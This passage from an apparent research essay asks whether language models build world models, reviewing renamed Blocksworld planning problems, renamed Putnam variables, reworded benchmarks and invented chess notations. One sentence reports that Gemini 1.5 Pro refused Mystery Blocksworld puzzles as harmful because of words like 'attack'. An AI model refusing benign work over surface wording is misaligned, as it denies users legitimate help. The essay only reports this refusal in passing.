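*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports the nearest recent result, which is about changed facts. Two models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning were given questions with a rule that contradicted what they had learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. In their written reasoning, the models relied on memorised facts instead. Training a model to reason therefore does not guarantee that it will follow an unfamiliar rule. But both models were small, and setting aside a known fact is a different task from reading a new alphabet.

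## Planning and mathematics problems with the names changed

Researchers have tested reasoning models on a block-stacking puzzle in which every action has a new, unrelated name. Others have renamed the variables in competition mathematics problems, reworded school problems, and asked models to restate theorems in the vocabulary of a neighbouring field.

### One puzzle in two vocabularies

Blocksworld is a standard test in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another, or unstack one from another. The solver is given the starting towers and the goal, and has to list the actions in order.

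*PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning problems for language models, also contains versions of Blocksworld that use misleading words or random strings as names. The version with misleading words is Mystery Blocksworld. Here is the action of picking up block A in both vocabularies:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up A | Attack A |
| Must be true first | Nothing is on top of A; A is on the table; the hand is empty | Province A; Planet A; Harmony |
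| Becomes true | The hand is holding A | Pain A |
| Stops being true | The three facts that had to be true first | Province A; Planet A; Harmony |

Suppose block B is on block C, and the goal is to have C on B. The plan is to unstack B from C, put B down, pick up C and stack C on B. In Mystery Blocksworld, the same goal is written as "C craves B", and the same plan is to feast B from C, succumb B, attack C and overcome C from B. Every plan in one version corresponds to a plan in the other, and a conventional planning program treats the two as the same problem.

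The renaming is formally a re-encoding, but it removes hints that a person would also use. The plain prompt in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) never mentions that a block leaves the table when the hand picks it up, because the words make it obvious. Anyone who has seen a tower also knows that you reach the bottom block by first removing the ones above it. The words "province" and "craves" don't suggest this, so the solver has to work it out from the rules. People struggle with this kind of change too, as the monster versions of the Tower of Hanoi showed.

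### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

Valmeekam and colleagues gave language models 600 problems with three to five blocks. The table shows the percentage each model solved without a worked example in the prompt. The random-string result for GPT-4 comes from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), and the one for o1-mini comes from *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024).

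| Model | Plain names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3 | 0.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | 0.8 | – |
| o1-mini | 56.6 | 19.1 | 3.5 |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |

The first three models solved almost nothing once the names had changed. A worked example that tracked the state after every action raised GPT-4's score on Mystery Blocksworld only to 9%. In the 2023 study, swapping one worked example for another made an older model, InstructGPT-3, fail on plain problems it had solved. Valmeekam and colleagues took this as a sign that InstructGPT-3 mainly matched patterns and had not built an internal model from the prompt.

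In another test, GPT-4 received the full key to the Mystery vocabulary. The prompt defined "Province object a", for example, as meaning that nothing is on top of block A, and included a suggestion to translate the problem, solve it, and translate the answer back. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems. Even with a perfect translation, it could not have done much better than the 35% it solved in plain wording. But if it had lacked only the link between the two vocabularies, the key should have brought its score closer to 35%. This counts against the narrow-coverage explanation for GPT-4, although translating in both directions also gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

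OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, did much better on Mystery Blocksworld. They also took longer when the names were changed. On average, o1-preview spent 40 seconds on a plain problem, 83 on one with misleading words and 111 on one with random strings. In Logistics, another standard planning test, random strings lowered its score from 94% to 52% and doubled the time it took.

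Even with plain names, o1-preview failed many problems. It solved 24% of a set of larger Blocksworld problems, each needing at least 20 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 problems with plain names and impossible goals, it correctly labelled 27 as impossible and produced a full but necessarily wrong plan for 54.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp published the newest scores in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) and have since added models from 2026. They wrote 360 new problems in eight planning domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and replaced every name with a random string.

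| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |

The best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234 problems in either version. For the strongest model, reasoning has closed most of the gap, on problems much harder than those GPT-4 failed to solve. Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld problems with random strings (39 of 45) than with the original names (35). DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, solved 19 with the original names but only 3 with random strings, so reasoning alone does not always prevent a drop. Several stronger models came out later in 2026, but no one seems to have published their results on renamed planning problems.

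Memory of familiar puzzles can't account for most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the renamed problems. In its written reasoning, the model regularly identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their rules alone. But after renaming, it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the other four.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro also found very short plans in disguised problems about rewriting graphs, and argues that the model reasons about a problem's structure. Corrêa and colleagues' results support this, at least in that the strongest models no longer depend on the names.

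### Misleading words and random strings

The ordinary meanings of words like "attack" and "feast" may interfere with the solver's reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues could not score Gemini 1.5 Pro on Mystery Blocksworld because it treated the problems as harmful and refused to answer. A model that fails on misleading words might therefore do well with neutral names.

Both o1 models did worse with random strings than with misleading words, the opposite of what we would expect if interference were the main problem. But the problems with random strings also used a new prompt format, and format can greatly affect results. GPT-4 solved 35% of the plain problems in English but only 18% in PDDL, the formal language that planning programs use. The random names were also strings of 16 letters and digits, which a model has to copy exactly.

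In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) kept the format fixed and replaced the names a few at a time with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model without special training in reasoning, solved 27 of 40 small Blocksworld problems with the original names, 19 with half the names replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. Meaningless tokens have no prior meanings that could mislead the model, so losing the familiar names seems to be enough to lower its score. With only 40 problems, the size of the drop is uncertain.

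New names can also interfere with solving the puzzles. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B the same 300 puzzles under 15 sets of names. It solved 96% with plain names, but between 5% and 47% with the others. It did worst when the new names formed a coherent story, such as a court case or a year of gardening, and better when they were mostly unrelated. The other sets all remove the same hints about blocks, so the differences between them must come from the new words.

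One of the 15 sets used random strings. QwQ-32B identified those puzzles as Blocksworld, translated the names and solved them in about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other sets. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included a similar version. Random strings are therefore not always a neutral test, because some models may have learned to associate them with Blocksworld.

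### Inside a reasoning model

Kharlapenko and colleagues also recorded QwQ-32B's internal activity while it reasoned. At first, the activity for "attack", which meant "pick up" in one set of names, differed from the activity for the word that meant "pick up" in another set. The two became more alike as the model wrote, and the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. The activity for different actions, such as picking up and stacking, became less alike.

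To test whether this affected the answers, the researchers took the activity for each action from late in successful solutions and added it near the start of new ones. Accuracy rose from about a third to as much as 43%. Averaging the activity over many sets of names worked best, so the useful part seems to reflect what an action does rather than what it is called.

This is the kind of causal evidence that Li and colleagues ask for, and it shows that a model can connect new names to a shared representation while it works. But that representation covers the actions and the relations between blocks. The evidence does not show that the model tracks where each block is, which a world model of the puzzle would require. QwQ-32B's base model developed similar representations when it read QwQ's reasoning, so training in reasoning may have helped mainly by making the model write enough for the connection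 to form.

### New names or a new problem

In mathematics, names usually matter less. Readers are used to textbooks calling a radius either r or x. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, used a method called GAP to measure how much names affect language models. They applied it to all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students in North America.

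One of these problems concerns a buoy made of a cylinder with a cone at each end. Its volume is

V = (5/3)πr²h

and the solver has to find the shape with the largest volume for a given surface area. GAP renames the variables in four ways. The letters r and h can become descriptive words (radius and altitude), unrelated words (monument and daybreak), misleading words or random strings. In the misleading version, for instance, the volume has the name `surfacearea`. The equation and the answer stay the same, so each renaming is a re-encoding.

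GAP also rewrites the problem itself, which makes it a content change. The two cones become one cone half as tall, and the painted area no longer includes the surface where the parts meet. The solver can follow the same plan as before: write the area and volume in terms of r and h, eliminate one variable, differentiate, check the endpoints and give the best ratio. But the answer changes from h/r = 2/√5, about 0.89, to about 1.55, the solution of

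15(h/r)³ − 32(h/r)² + 96(h/r) − 128 = 0

If a model does worse only after renaming, Hao and colleagues conclude that it has trouble keeping track of what each name stands for. If it does worse only after rewriting, they conclude that it has trouble carrying a plan over to a new setting. If it does worse after both, they take this as a sign of a more general weakness. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by seven of their 18 models.

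| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Random | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| o4-mini | 41.5 | 43.0 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3 | 28.2 | 29.3 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
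| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

Renaming lowered most models' scores by a few points at most, while rewriting often lowered them by more than ten. Hao and colleagues also tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a sample of 100 problems, and both changes lowered its score by more. Random names took it from 59% to 47%, and rewriting took it from 57% to 33%. Hao and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of current models is transferring a plan, and that this weakness does not disappear as models get stronger.

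But many of the rewritten problems are harder. The new buoy problem, for example, ends in a cubic equation instead of a neat square root. Hao and colleagues used another language model to compare each rewritten problem with its source, without labelling which was which. It rated 487 of the rewritten problems harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. On those 537, rewriting lowered the average score by 3.4 points, compared with about 10 points on the whole set. The most harmful kind of renaming lowered it by 2.0 points on the same problems. Rewriting still lowered scores more than renaming did, but greater difficulty seems to explain most of the gap.

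Hao and colleagues also gave models the beginning of an expert's solution to problems they had solved in their original form but failed after a change. This helped with renamed problems but made no reliable difference with rewritten ones. Giving models the beginning of their own earlier solution, with the new names put in, made no reliable difference on renamed problems. If the models had only lost track of the names, their own solution might have been expected to help.

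### Rewording can help as well as hurt

A model's score can change little even when many of its individual answers change. When GAP renamed the variables, the median model failed about 40% of the problems it had previously solved, yet overall scores fell by only a few points. The models must also have solved many renamed problems that they had failed in their original form.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measured how rewording can raise or lower scores. They reworded problems from three benchmarks in about 20 ways each, for example by adding a story about a farmer, changing the layout or making the request more polite. Eight open models answered every version. The table shows three results from the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school problems) and MATH-Hard. A problem counts towards the lowest score only if the model solved every version, and towards the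 highest if it solved at least one.

| Model and benchmark | Lowest | Original wording | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 38.2 | 93.4 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 4.4 | 48.0 | 88.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-Hard | 0.0 | 9.0 | 46.6 |

These ranges are wide partly because of the counting method. A model that answered each version correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would solve all 20 versions of only 36% of problems. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. This is partly unavoidable, because a model that already scores 93% can gain at most seven points.

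Models lost 49% of their correct answers when a problem was split into a series of smaller questions, and 12% when blank space was added. Largely the same changes did the most harm across models. However, language models both wrote the new versions and checked that the answers had stayed the same, and no person verified their work. Some of the more drastic changes may have lost information, and so not been re-encodings.

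The study still gives a useful baseline because it shows that ordinary rewording, with no unfamiliar notation, can change whether a model answers correctly, in either direction. A few failures after a change of names are therefore weak evidence about world models unless the tester also knows how often harmless changes cause failures. A failure in the original wording also doesn't prove inability if the model succeeds after a small change.

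### Stories, equations and programs

A model that writes a program can leave the arithmetic to the computer, so any remaining difference between versions of a problem should come from understanding it. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, tested this on school algebra. Each problem came as a story, an equation and a description of the equation in words. In one story, George rides out of town by bus at 20 miles per hour, walks back at 3, and is away for six hours. The solver has to find how far he went. The equation is

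x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6

Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either gave the answer at once or wrote a Python program to compute it. All did better on some versions of the problems than on others, mostly by modest amounts. Writing a program did not consistently reduce these differences, and for Llama 3.3 it increased them. It also led to new kinds of failure, because some programs crashed and some answers broke the strict output rules. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures came from breaking those rules, so they reveal little about its mathematical ability.

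The story and the equation test different things, though. A reader of the story has to work out that the outward and return journeys are equally long and that their times add up to six hours, while the equation already includes both facts. A model that solves the equation but fails on the story may therefore have trouble representing the situation, while the reverse would suggest trouble with the notation or the algebra. Rewriting a story as an equation is not a pure re-encoding, because it removes the step in which a world model would be most useful.

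### Adding the condition that a new vocabulary needs

A mathematician who restates a theorem in the vocabulary of another area of mathematics sometimes has to add a condition that was implicit in the original wording. For example, every vector space has a basis, a set of elements from which one can build every other element in exactly one way. A vector space is a kind of module, one whose multipliers come from a field, which is a number system in which one can divide by anything except zero. Not every module has a basis, so the correct translation of the theorem is "every module over a field has a basis".

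In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to translate statements like this between fields. When the new vocabulary was more general, 60.6% of the translations covered more objects than the original statement, and none covered fewer. When it was less general, 28.3% covered fewer and 0.3% covered more. With a simple prompt, Claude Opus 5 wrote down the missing condition in 8 of the 37 translations that needed it. The automatic count misses some wordings, so the true number may be higher.

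When the prompt asked for every necessary condition, Claude added this one in 33 of the 37 cases. But it also kept the condition more often when translating into the narrower vocabulary, where it was redundant. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned which terms correspond in the two vocabularies, but not the rules that make a translation faithful.

That may be too strong, because a broader theorem can be true and even more useful. Claude preserved the original scope in 6 of the 12 cases where dropping the condition would have made the statement false, and in none of the 21 cases where dropping it made no difference. This suggests that the statement's meaning has some effect on the model's translation, though a 50% success rate on the cases that matter is poor. The test helps assess the narrow-coverage explanation because it examines the translation itself, and it shows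 that a model can use two vocabularies well and still change a statement's scope when translating between them.

### World models and robustness

The Blocksworld tests are the most relevant to world models because each problem has a definite state that a solver must track to produce a valid plan. Many Putnam problems have no changing state, so a performance drop in GAP is stronger evidence about how robustly a model reasons than about whether it represents a situation. The benchmark questions that Thakur and colleagues reworded include tests of factual knowledge, which may not require a world model.

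The drop in accuracy also seems to depend on how much the original names helped. Most models lost a few points when r and h were renamed, probably because mathematical writing uses so many different letters for the same thing. GPT-4 lost nearly all its accuracy when "on" and "clear" were renamed. In Blocksworld those words connect the rules to a lot of text about real objects, and a model that relies on this connection may have a world model of stacked blocks that works only when the problem uses familiar words.

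The recovery of reasoning models fits the idea that renaming adds the extra work of translation. These models take longer on renamed problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens. More reasoning also greatly reduced GPT-5's illegal moves in random chess positions. But the newer models differ from the older ones in many ways besides how much they can write. They also improved on plain problems, so part of the recovery may come from better planning.

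A model can also solve a renamed problem without translating it. In a Mystery solution that Valmeekam and colleagues print, o1-preview lists the facts each action needs, adds and removes, using "province", "pain" and "harmony" throughout, and never mentions blocks. OpenAI hid the model's private reasoning, so it may have translated the problem there. But the visible steps are enough to solve the problem. They record the state accurately in the text, which a model could do by following the rules one at a time, with or without an internal picture of the towers.

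## Telling a missing world model from narrow training coverage

The experiments in the previous sections changed different things and used different controls:

| Test | What changed | What stayed the same | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waters and Gobet: chess players' recall | Each piece stood on a corner of its square | The position | Grandmasters' recall fell from 84% to 40% | The same players on ordinary boards |
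| Gobet and Simon: chess players' recall | Left and right | The attacks and defences | Players lost about a fifth of their recall | Boards with colours exchanged, which caused no reliable loss |
| Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon: Tower of Hanoi | The story | The legal moves and the shortest solution | The hardest version took up to 16 times as long | The version with discs |
| Hu and colleagues: six language models scoring chess positions | The board, turned by 180 degrees | The notation and the value of the position | At most 11% of pairs were consistent | FEN rewritten as prose: 54 to 97% |
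| Pleiss and colleagues: language models choosing chess moves | The positions, with pieces on random squares | FEN and the rules | GPT-5 with moderate reasoning broke the rules in 12% of positions | Common openings: 0% |
| Chawla and colleagues: an Othello network | The names of the squares | The board and the rules | The two internal boards matched only after a rotation | Random directions, which matched less well |
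| Stevenson and colleagues: letter puzzles | The alphabet | The rules of the puzzles | GPT-4o fell from 85% to 48% | Adults: 88% and 89% |
| Corrêa and colleagues: 360 planning problems | Every name | The problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 instead of 245 | A conventional planner solved 234 either way |
| Hao and colleagues: Putnam problems | The names of the variables | The equations and answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78% to 73% | Rewritten problems: 64% |

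Comparing the sizes of losses across rows makes little sense, because the tests measured different things. Mirrored, rotated and random boards are also new positions, whereas the other six tests changed only the encoding. No test of a language model in the table combined a check that the model could read the new version, a measure of how much its answers vary anyway, and evidence from its internal activity, so the cause of the failures is debatable.

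### Inferring a missing model from chess errors

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, defines a world model as a lasting, updatable internal representation of some set of things. Ordinary chess programs have one, but in his view language models do not. They can play the opening by repeating common sequences, but by the middlegame there are too many possible positions for this, and they start making illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it tried to do so in a game a reader sent him. OpenAI's o3 tried to capture with a pinned pawn.

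Marcus also played noughts and crosses against Grok 3, using y and z in place of X and O. He won in four moves, but Grok did not detect his three in a row and kept playing. Without games in X and O for comparison, nobody can tell whether the new letters caused the defeat or Grok would have lost anyway.

yosefk (2025), in *LLMs aren’t world models*, makes a similar argument and adds a reason why a language model would not learn the board. He thinks that knowing where the pieces stand helps very little in predicting the next words of a chess game or its commentary, so training does little to produce that knowledge. To get away from memorised games, he deliberately played weak moves. One model tried to move a knight that wasn't there on about the tenth move. When he tried again in August 2025, the model lost track of the board by the ninth.

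The Othello networks are evidence against yosefk's reason. They learned only to predict moves, yet they developed an internal representation of the board that drives their predictions. Marcus himself accepts an early Othello result as the only solid one of its kind he has seen. But those networks were trained only on games, while chess is a tiny part of a general model's training, so the same process may work less well for chess in a general model.

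Marcus also argues that nobody can point to where a language model stores a fact, as one can with a database. The same is true of Othello-GPT, whose designers did not build a board into it. Researchers had to train probes to find one. So the lack of an explicit data structure doesn't settle whether a network represents the board.

Earlier sections showed that grandmasters and chess engines are inconsistent too, so a language model's errors are weaker evidence that it lacks a world model. Engines, however, don't lose track of pieces.

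yosefk anticipates a reply of this kind. People may fail a logic puzzle in one wording and solve it in another, he writes, but that does not excuse the machine, which should get no marks for a wrong answer. As a rule for marking, this is fair. Someone who needs a legal move is no better off for knowing that people make mistakes too. But a mark of zero doesn't reveal what caused the wrong answer.

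### One model, two layouts

*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes games in which GPT-3.5's ability to follow the rules depended largely on the layout of the prompt. When each message repeated all the moves so far in standard notation and GPT-3.5 had to reply with only its next move, it usually played legally for 20 to 30 moves. In one of these games, White chose a deliberately bizarre opening, and GPT-3.5 checkmated on move 19 without breaking a rule. When the two sides exchanged moves in an ordinary conversation, GPT-3.5 could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another.

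The conversation also contained all the moves, so GPT-3.5 had the same information about the game either way. The essay suggests that the full list worked better because it looks like the game records in the training data. A reader who tried FEN found that GPT-3.5 could not keep the FEN string correct and made its first illegal move on move 7.

These were only a few games, and even with the better layout GPT-3.5 tried an illegal move on move 20 in one. Still, a tester who had tried only the conversational layout would have badly underestimated what it could do. The layout may also have affected yosefk's games, in which the model chatted about its moves. But GPT-4 was much less sensitive to the layout than GPT-3.5, so the layout may not explain a failure in 2025.

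Better prompts do not help every newer model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) used six automatic methods to search for better prompts for eight models. Each model received puzzle positions in FEN with a list of the legal moves, and the methods could rewrite the instructions, add worked examples, or both. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.3% of the puzzles with a one-sentence instruction and 33.9% with prompts from the best method, the largest gain in the study. For four of the eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, no method produced a significant gain. But every prompt gave the board in FEN, so the search could not have revealed a skill that a model shows only when the board is written another way.

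Access to a list of legal moves can matter more than the format of the board. In *LLM CHESS*, the format made little difference to Grok 3 Mini, but its performance fell by almost 30% when it could no longer ask for the list, and o4-mini's fell by almost 10%. A player who can read the board and knows the rules could work out the legal moves unaided. A model that depends on the list has trouble either reading the board or knowing the rules, but the drop doesn't show which.

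The newest models rarely make illegal moves when the prompt gives them the position in several forms. The chessbenchllm leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, lists legal-move rates of 99.5% for GPT-6 Astra over 61 games and 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 over 11, so the examples in the two essays overstate how often the best models now fail. At every turn, chessbenchllm supplies the position in FEN, the same position as a grid, and the moves so far, so a model can use whichever encoding it reads best. Even with this help, if errors were independent, a model with a rate of 98.2% would attempt at least one illegal move in about half of all games in which it makes 40 moves.

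### When narrow coverage explains too much

Narrow coverage is a less convincing explanation when a language model makes errors in a common notation. Wen and colleagues point out that FEN, game records and UCI moves are so common online that language models have almost certainly seen them in training. If a model makes an illegal move from an ordinary FEN string, its defenders can't just blame unfamiliar notation. They might say that the position was unusual or, if it wasn't, that the wording of the question was new. That last defence assumes that training has to cover every question separately. A system that needed such coverage would have memorised its answers, so narrow coverage and a missing world model would be the same explanation.

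The critics' view can become just as hard to refute. yosefk notes that later models often no longer fail on his examples, and that some critics will then suspect the developers of adding similar questions to the training data or giving the model a chess engine. He doubts that anyone can measure how much of the world a model represents, partly because models easily memorise answers to specific questions. If critics treat every failure as proof that there is no world model and every success as mere memorisation, no result could count against their view.

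To avoid this, a tester has to estimate how well training covered an encoding before seeing the model fail in it. If the training set is public, the tester can count how often the notation occurs. Otherwise, a comprehension check gives an indirect measure. A model can have seen a notation in training without being able to use it, as Qwen3-8B's trouble with FEN shows.

The narrow-coverage explanation then makes the predictions described in the first section, and tests can show it to be wrong. If a model reads the new notation correctly and has plenty of room to write, but still fails at a task it can do in FEN, misreading did not cause the failure.

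### How coverage changes the odds

A failure is strong evidence of a missing model only if a system with a model would probably have passed. Suppose a tester thinks a system is equally likely to have a model of the board or not. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) Without a model, the system fails the test with probability 0.95. With a model, it still fails with probability 0.8, because the encoding is unfamiliar. If the system fails, the probability that it has no model is

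0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8) = 0.54

The failure has moved the tester only from 50% to 54%. Now suppose that training covered the encoding well, so that a system with a model fails with probability 0.1. The calculation becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.1) = 0.90

and the same failure has moved the tester from 50% to 90%.

Repeating the test in the unfamiliar encoding adds little evidence beyond the first failure if the system can't read the notation, because it will fail every time for the same reason. Ten failures would raise the probability of a missing model to 85% only if they were independent.

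The figure of 0.95 is also too high for an ordinary position in FEN, where a system without a model can often pass by using memorised patterns. Suppose such a system fails only 30% of the time and a system with a model fails 10% of the time. A failure then raises the probability of a missing model to 75%, but a pass raises the probability of a model only to 56%. Failures are most informative when the notation is familiar and the position is strange, because memorised patterns don't help and unfamiliar notation can't explain the failure. Illegal moves on random boards in FEN are therefore harder to explain away than errors in an invented notation.

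A pass in an unfamiliar encoding is much stronger evidence than a failure. With the first set of numbers, a system with a world model passes with probability 0.2 and a system without one passes with probability 0.05, so a pass raises the probability that the system has a world model from 50% to 80%.

Even then, a pass does not prove that the system holds the state internally. It may have redrawn the board in its written reasoning or run a program. It may also have seen the supposedly new encoding in training, as QwQ-32B probably had with Blocksworld problems written in random strings. If all the test positions were ordinary, the representation might still fail on unusual ones.

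### A test that could separate the explanations

A tester could invent a chess notation by numbering the squares from 1 to 64, in the order in which FEN lists them, and renaming the pieces. If a king is T and a rook is M, the rook endgame from the first section becomes

`White T63 M60; Black T7 M1; White to move`

followed by the remaining fields. The rook's move from d1 to d7 becomes `60-12`. The prompt explains the notation in full. The test then has six steps:

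1. Prove that the two versions are equivalent. A program translates every position into the new notation and back, and checks that the result matches the original.
2. Measure the noise. The model answers each question several times in FEN, with the same prompt and with harmless changes of wording.
3. Test translation separately. The model rewrites positions from the new notation in FEN, without choosing a move.
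4. Vary how familiar the positions are. The model gets both ordinary and random positions in both notations.
5. Train the model briefly on reading the new notation, then test it on a task that the training left out, such as choosing moves in new positions.
6. Probe the model's internal activity for the board, and alter that activity to see whether the moves change to match.

It is easy to prove that two chess notations are equivalent, but rewriting a problem in ordinary language often changes its meaning. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a set of mathematics problems that human translators had put into several languages. Mistranslations and errors in extracting the models' answers had greatly distorted the results, in which models seemed to do worse in some languages than in English. In one problem, a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that, but the German version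 applies the lower price to every glass after the first. Ten glasses would cost $40 in English and $32 in German, so a model could be marked wrong for answering the German question correctly.

Repeating the same prompt alone can make a result look more reliable than it is. Lesort and colleagues tested each model three times with the same starting prompt. The standard deviation of the overall score was at most 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers every time. Changing the prompt while keeping the positions and notation the same had much larger effects. One method that only added worked examples raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's score by six points and lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's by more than eight. A drop after re-encoding is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clearly larger than the changes caused by revising the prompt.

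A badly formatted answer can also be mistaken for an illegal move. Muse Spark 1.2, one of the eight models, gave illegal moves 9% of the time, even though the prompt listed all the legal ones. Lesort and colleagues suggest that formatting may cause errors like these. A tester who counts illegal moves should count unreadable answers separately.

Testing both ordinary and random positions shows whether the notation or the type of position causes the errors, because a model without a world model should fail on random positions even in FEN. If the model does worse both on random positions and in the new notation, it may represent only ordinary boards correctly and also have trouble reading the new notation. The ordinary and random sets need similar shares of positions with a king in check, but in Pleiss and colleagues' sets these shares differed.

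### How much of a failure translation can explain

The translation test also lets a tester predict the model's score in the new notation. Let t be the share of positions it translates correctly, s its accuracy in the usual notation, and g the accuracy it would get by guessing. Then

accuracy = t × s + (1 − t) × g

The model does as well as usual on the positions it translates correctly and guesses on the rest. Suppose it finds a good move in 90% of positions in FEN, and guessing would succeed in 2%. For two possible values of t, the formula gives

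t = 0.35: 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.02 = 0.33

t = 0.95: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.86

Suppose the model scores 0.30 in the new notation, a drop of 0.60. If t is 0.35, failed translation could explain all but 0.03 of the drop, and with 200 test positions, chance alone would often produce a difference of that size. If t is 0.95, translation errors account for only 0.04 of the drop, so something else must be wrong. The model might rely on patterns in FEN strings, or it might reach its output limit before it finishes.

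The formula assumes that a model is equally likely to translate easy and hard positions correctly, but crowded boards are probably harder both to translate and to solve. Suppose half the boards are simple, with t = 0.6 and s = 1.0, and half are crowded, with t = 0.1 and s = 0.8. The averages are still 0.35 and 0.9, but the predicted accuracy rises from 0.33 to 0.35. This change is small, and the tester can avoid the problem by calculating separately for each kind of board.

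The formula also assumes that the model guesses whenever its translation is wrong, but a board with one misplaced pawn may still lead to the right move. Its result depends on whether the tester scores translations by square or by whole board. A model that gets each of the 64 squares right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would score 98% by square but only 27% by whole board.

A model that can translate between notations when asked may not do so when a task requires it. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to turn FEN into grids, work out the next board on a grid, and turn grids back into FEN, but they never showed it all three steps in a row. On the complete task, it got 0.3% of boards exactly right. If each step had worked only half the time, it would have got about 12%. A version trained on the complete sequence got 91.2%.

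The version trained on separate steps got 64% of the ranks right when combining the steps. Copying the old board unchanged would have scored at least 75%, since a chess move changes at most two of the eight ranks.

Language models have similar trouble with other combined tasks. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) uses tasks that models had solved in all three attempts when each was given alone. When one prompt contained several of these tasks, accuracy fell on every dataset except two whose questions need little reasoning. In most datasets, fewer than 1% of the answers reached the length limit, so lack of space was not the main cause.

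A high t with a low score can therefore mean that the model has both skills but doesn't combine them, which a tester could mistake for a missing world model. A tester can check this by making the model write its translation before it chooses a move. If its score rises to about the predicted level, it had both skills.

### Training on one board format and testing on another

Briefly training a model in one notation and testing it in another can show whether what it learns carries over. As the first section described, Qwen3-8B improved in FEN after learning best moves on grids. Kim and colleagues also trained it on positions in FEN, after which it found 18.1% of the best moves in FEN and 14.6% on grids. So skill carried over both ways, though rather better from grids to FEN.

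Kim and colleagues' results for another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, show that adding training tasks can raise a model's score in one notation and lower it in another. After training on best moves in FEN, the model found 17.2% of them in FEN and 15.2% on grids. They then trained another version that also learned to predict legal moves and the next board, still in FEN. This version found 18.5% in FEN but only 7.7% on grids. The extra training covered more of the rules of chess, so it probably didn't remove what the model had learned about the game. Yet someone who tested both versions only on grids would have concluded that the second had learned about half as much.

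The same researchers trained Qwen3-8B on different mixtures of formats to predict the board after a given move. The table shows the percentage of boards the model got exactly right. In the last column, the model received FEN and had to answer in FEN, but worked on a grid in between.

| Training examples | FEN | Grid | FEN through a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the kind tested | 61.3 | 93.4 | 91.2 |
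| FEN and grid | 74.1 | 90.8 | 1.6 |
| FEN, grid, and FEN through a grid | 80.5 | 93.7 | 91.7 |
| All of these and direct conversion | 86.0 | 95.3 | 93.9 |

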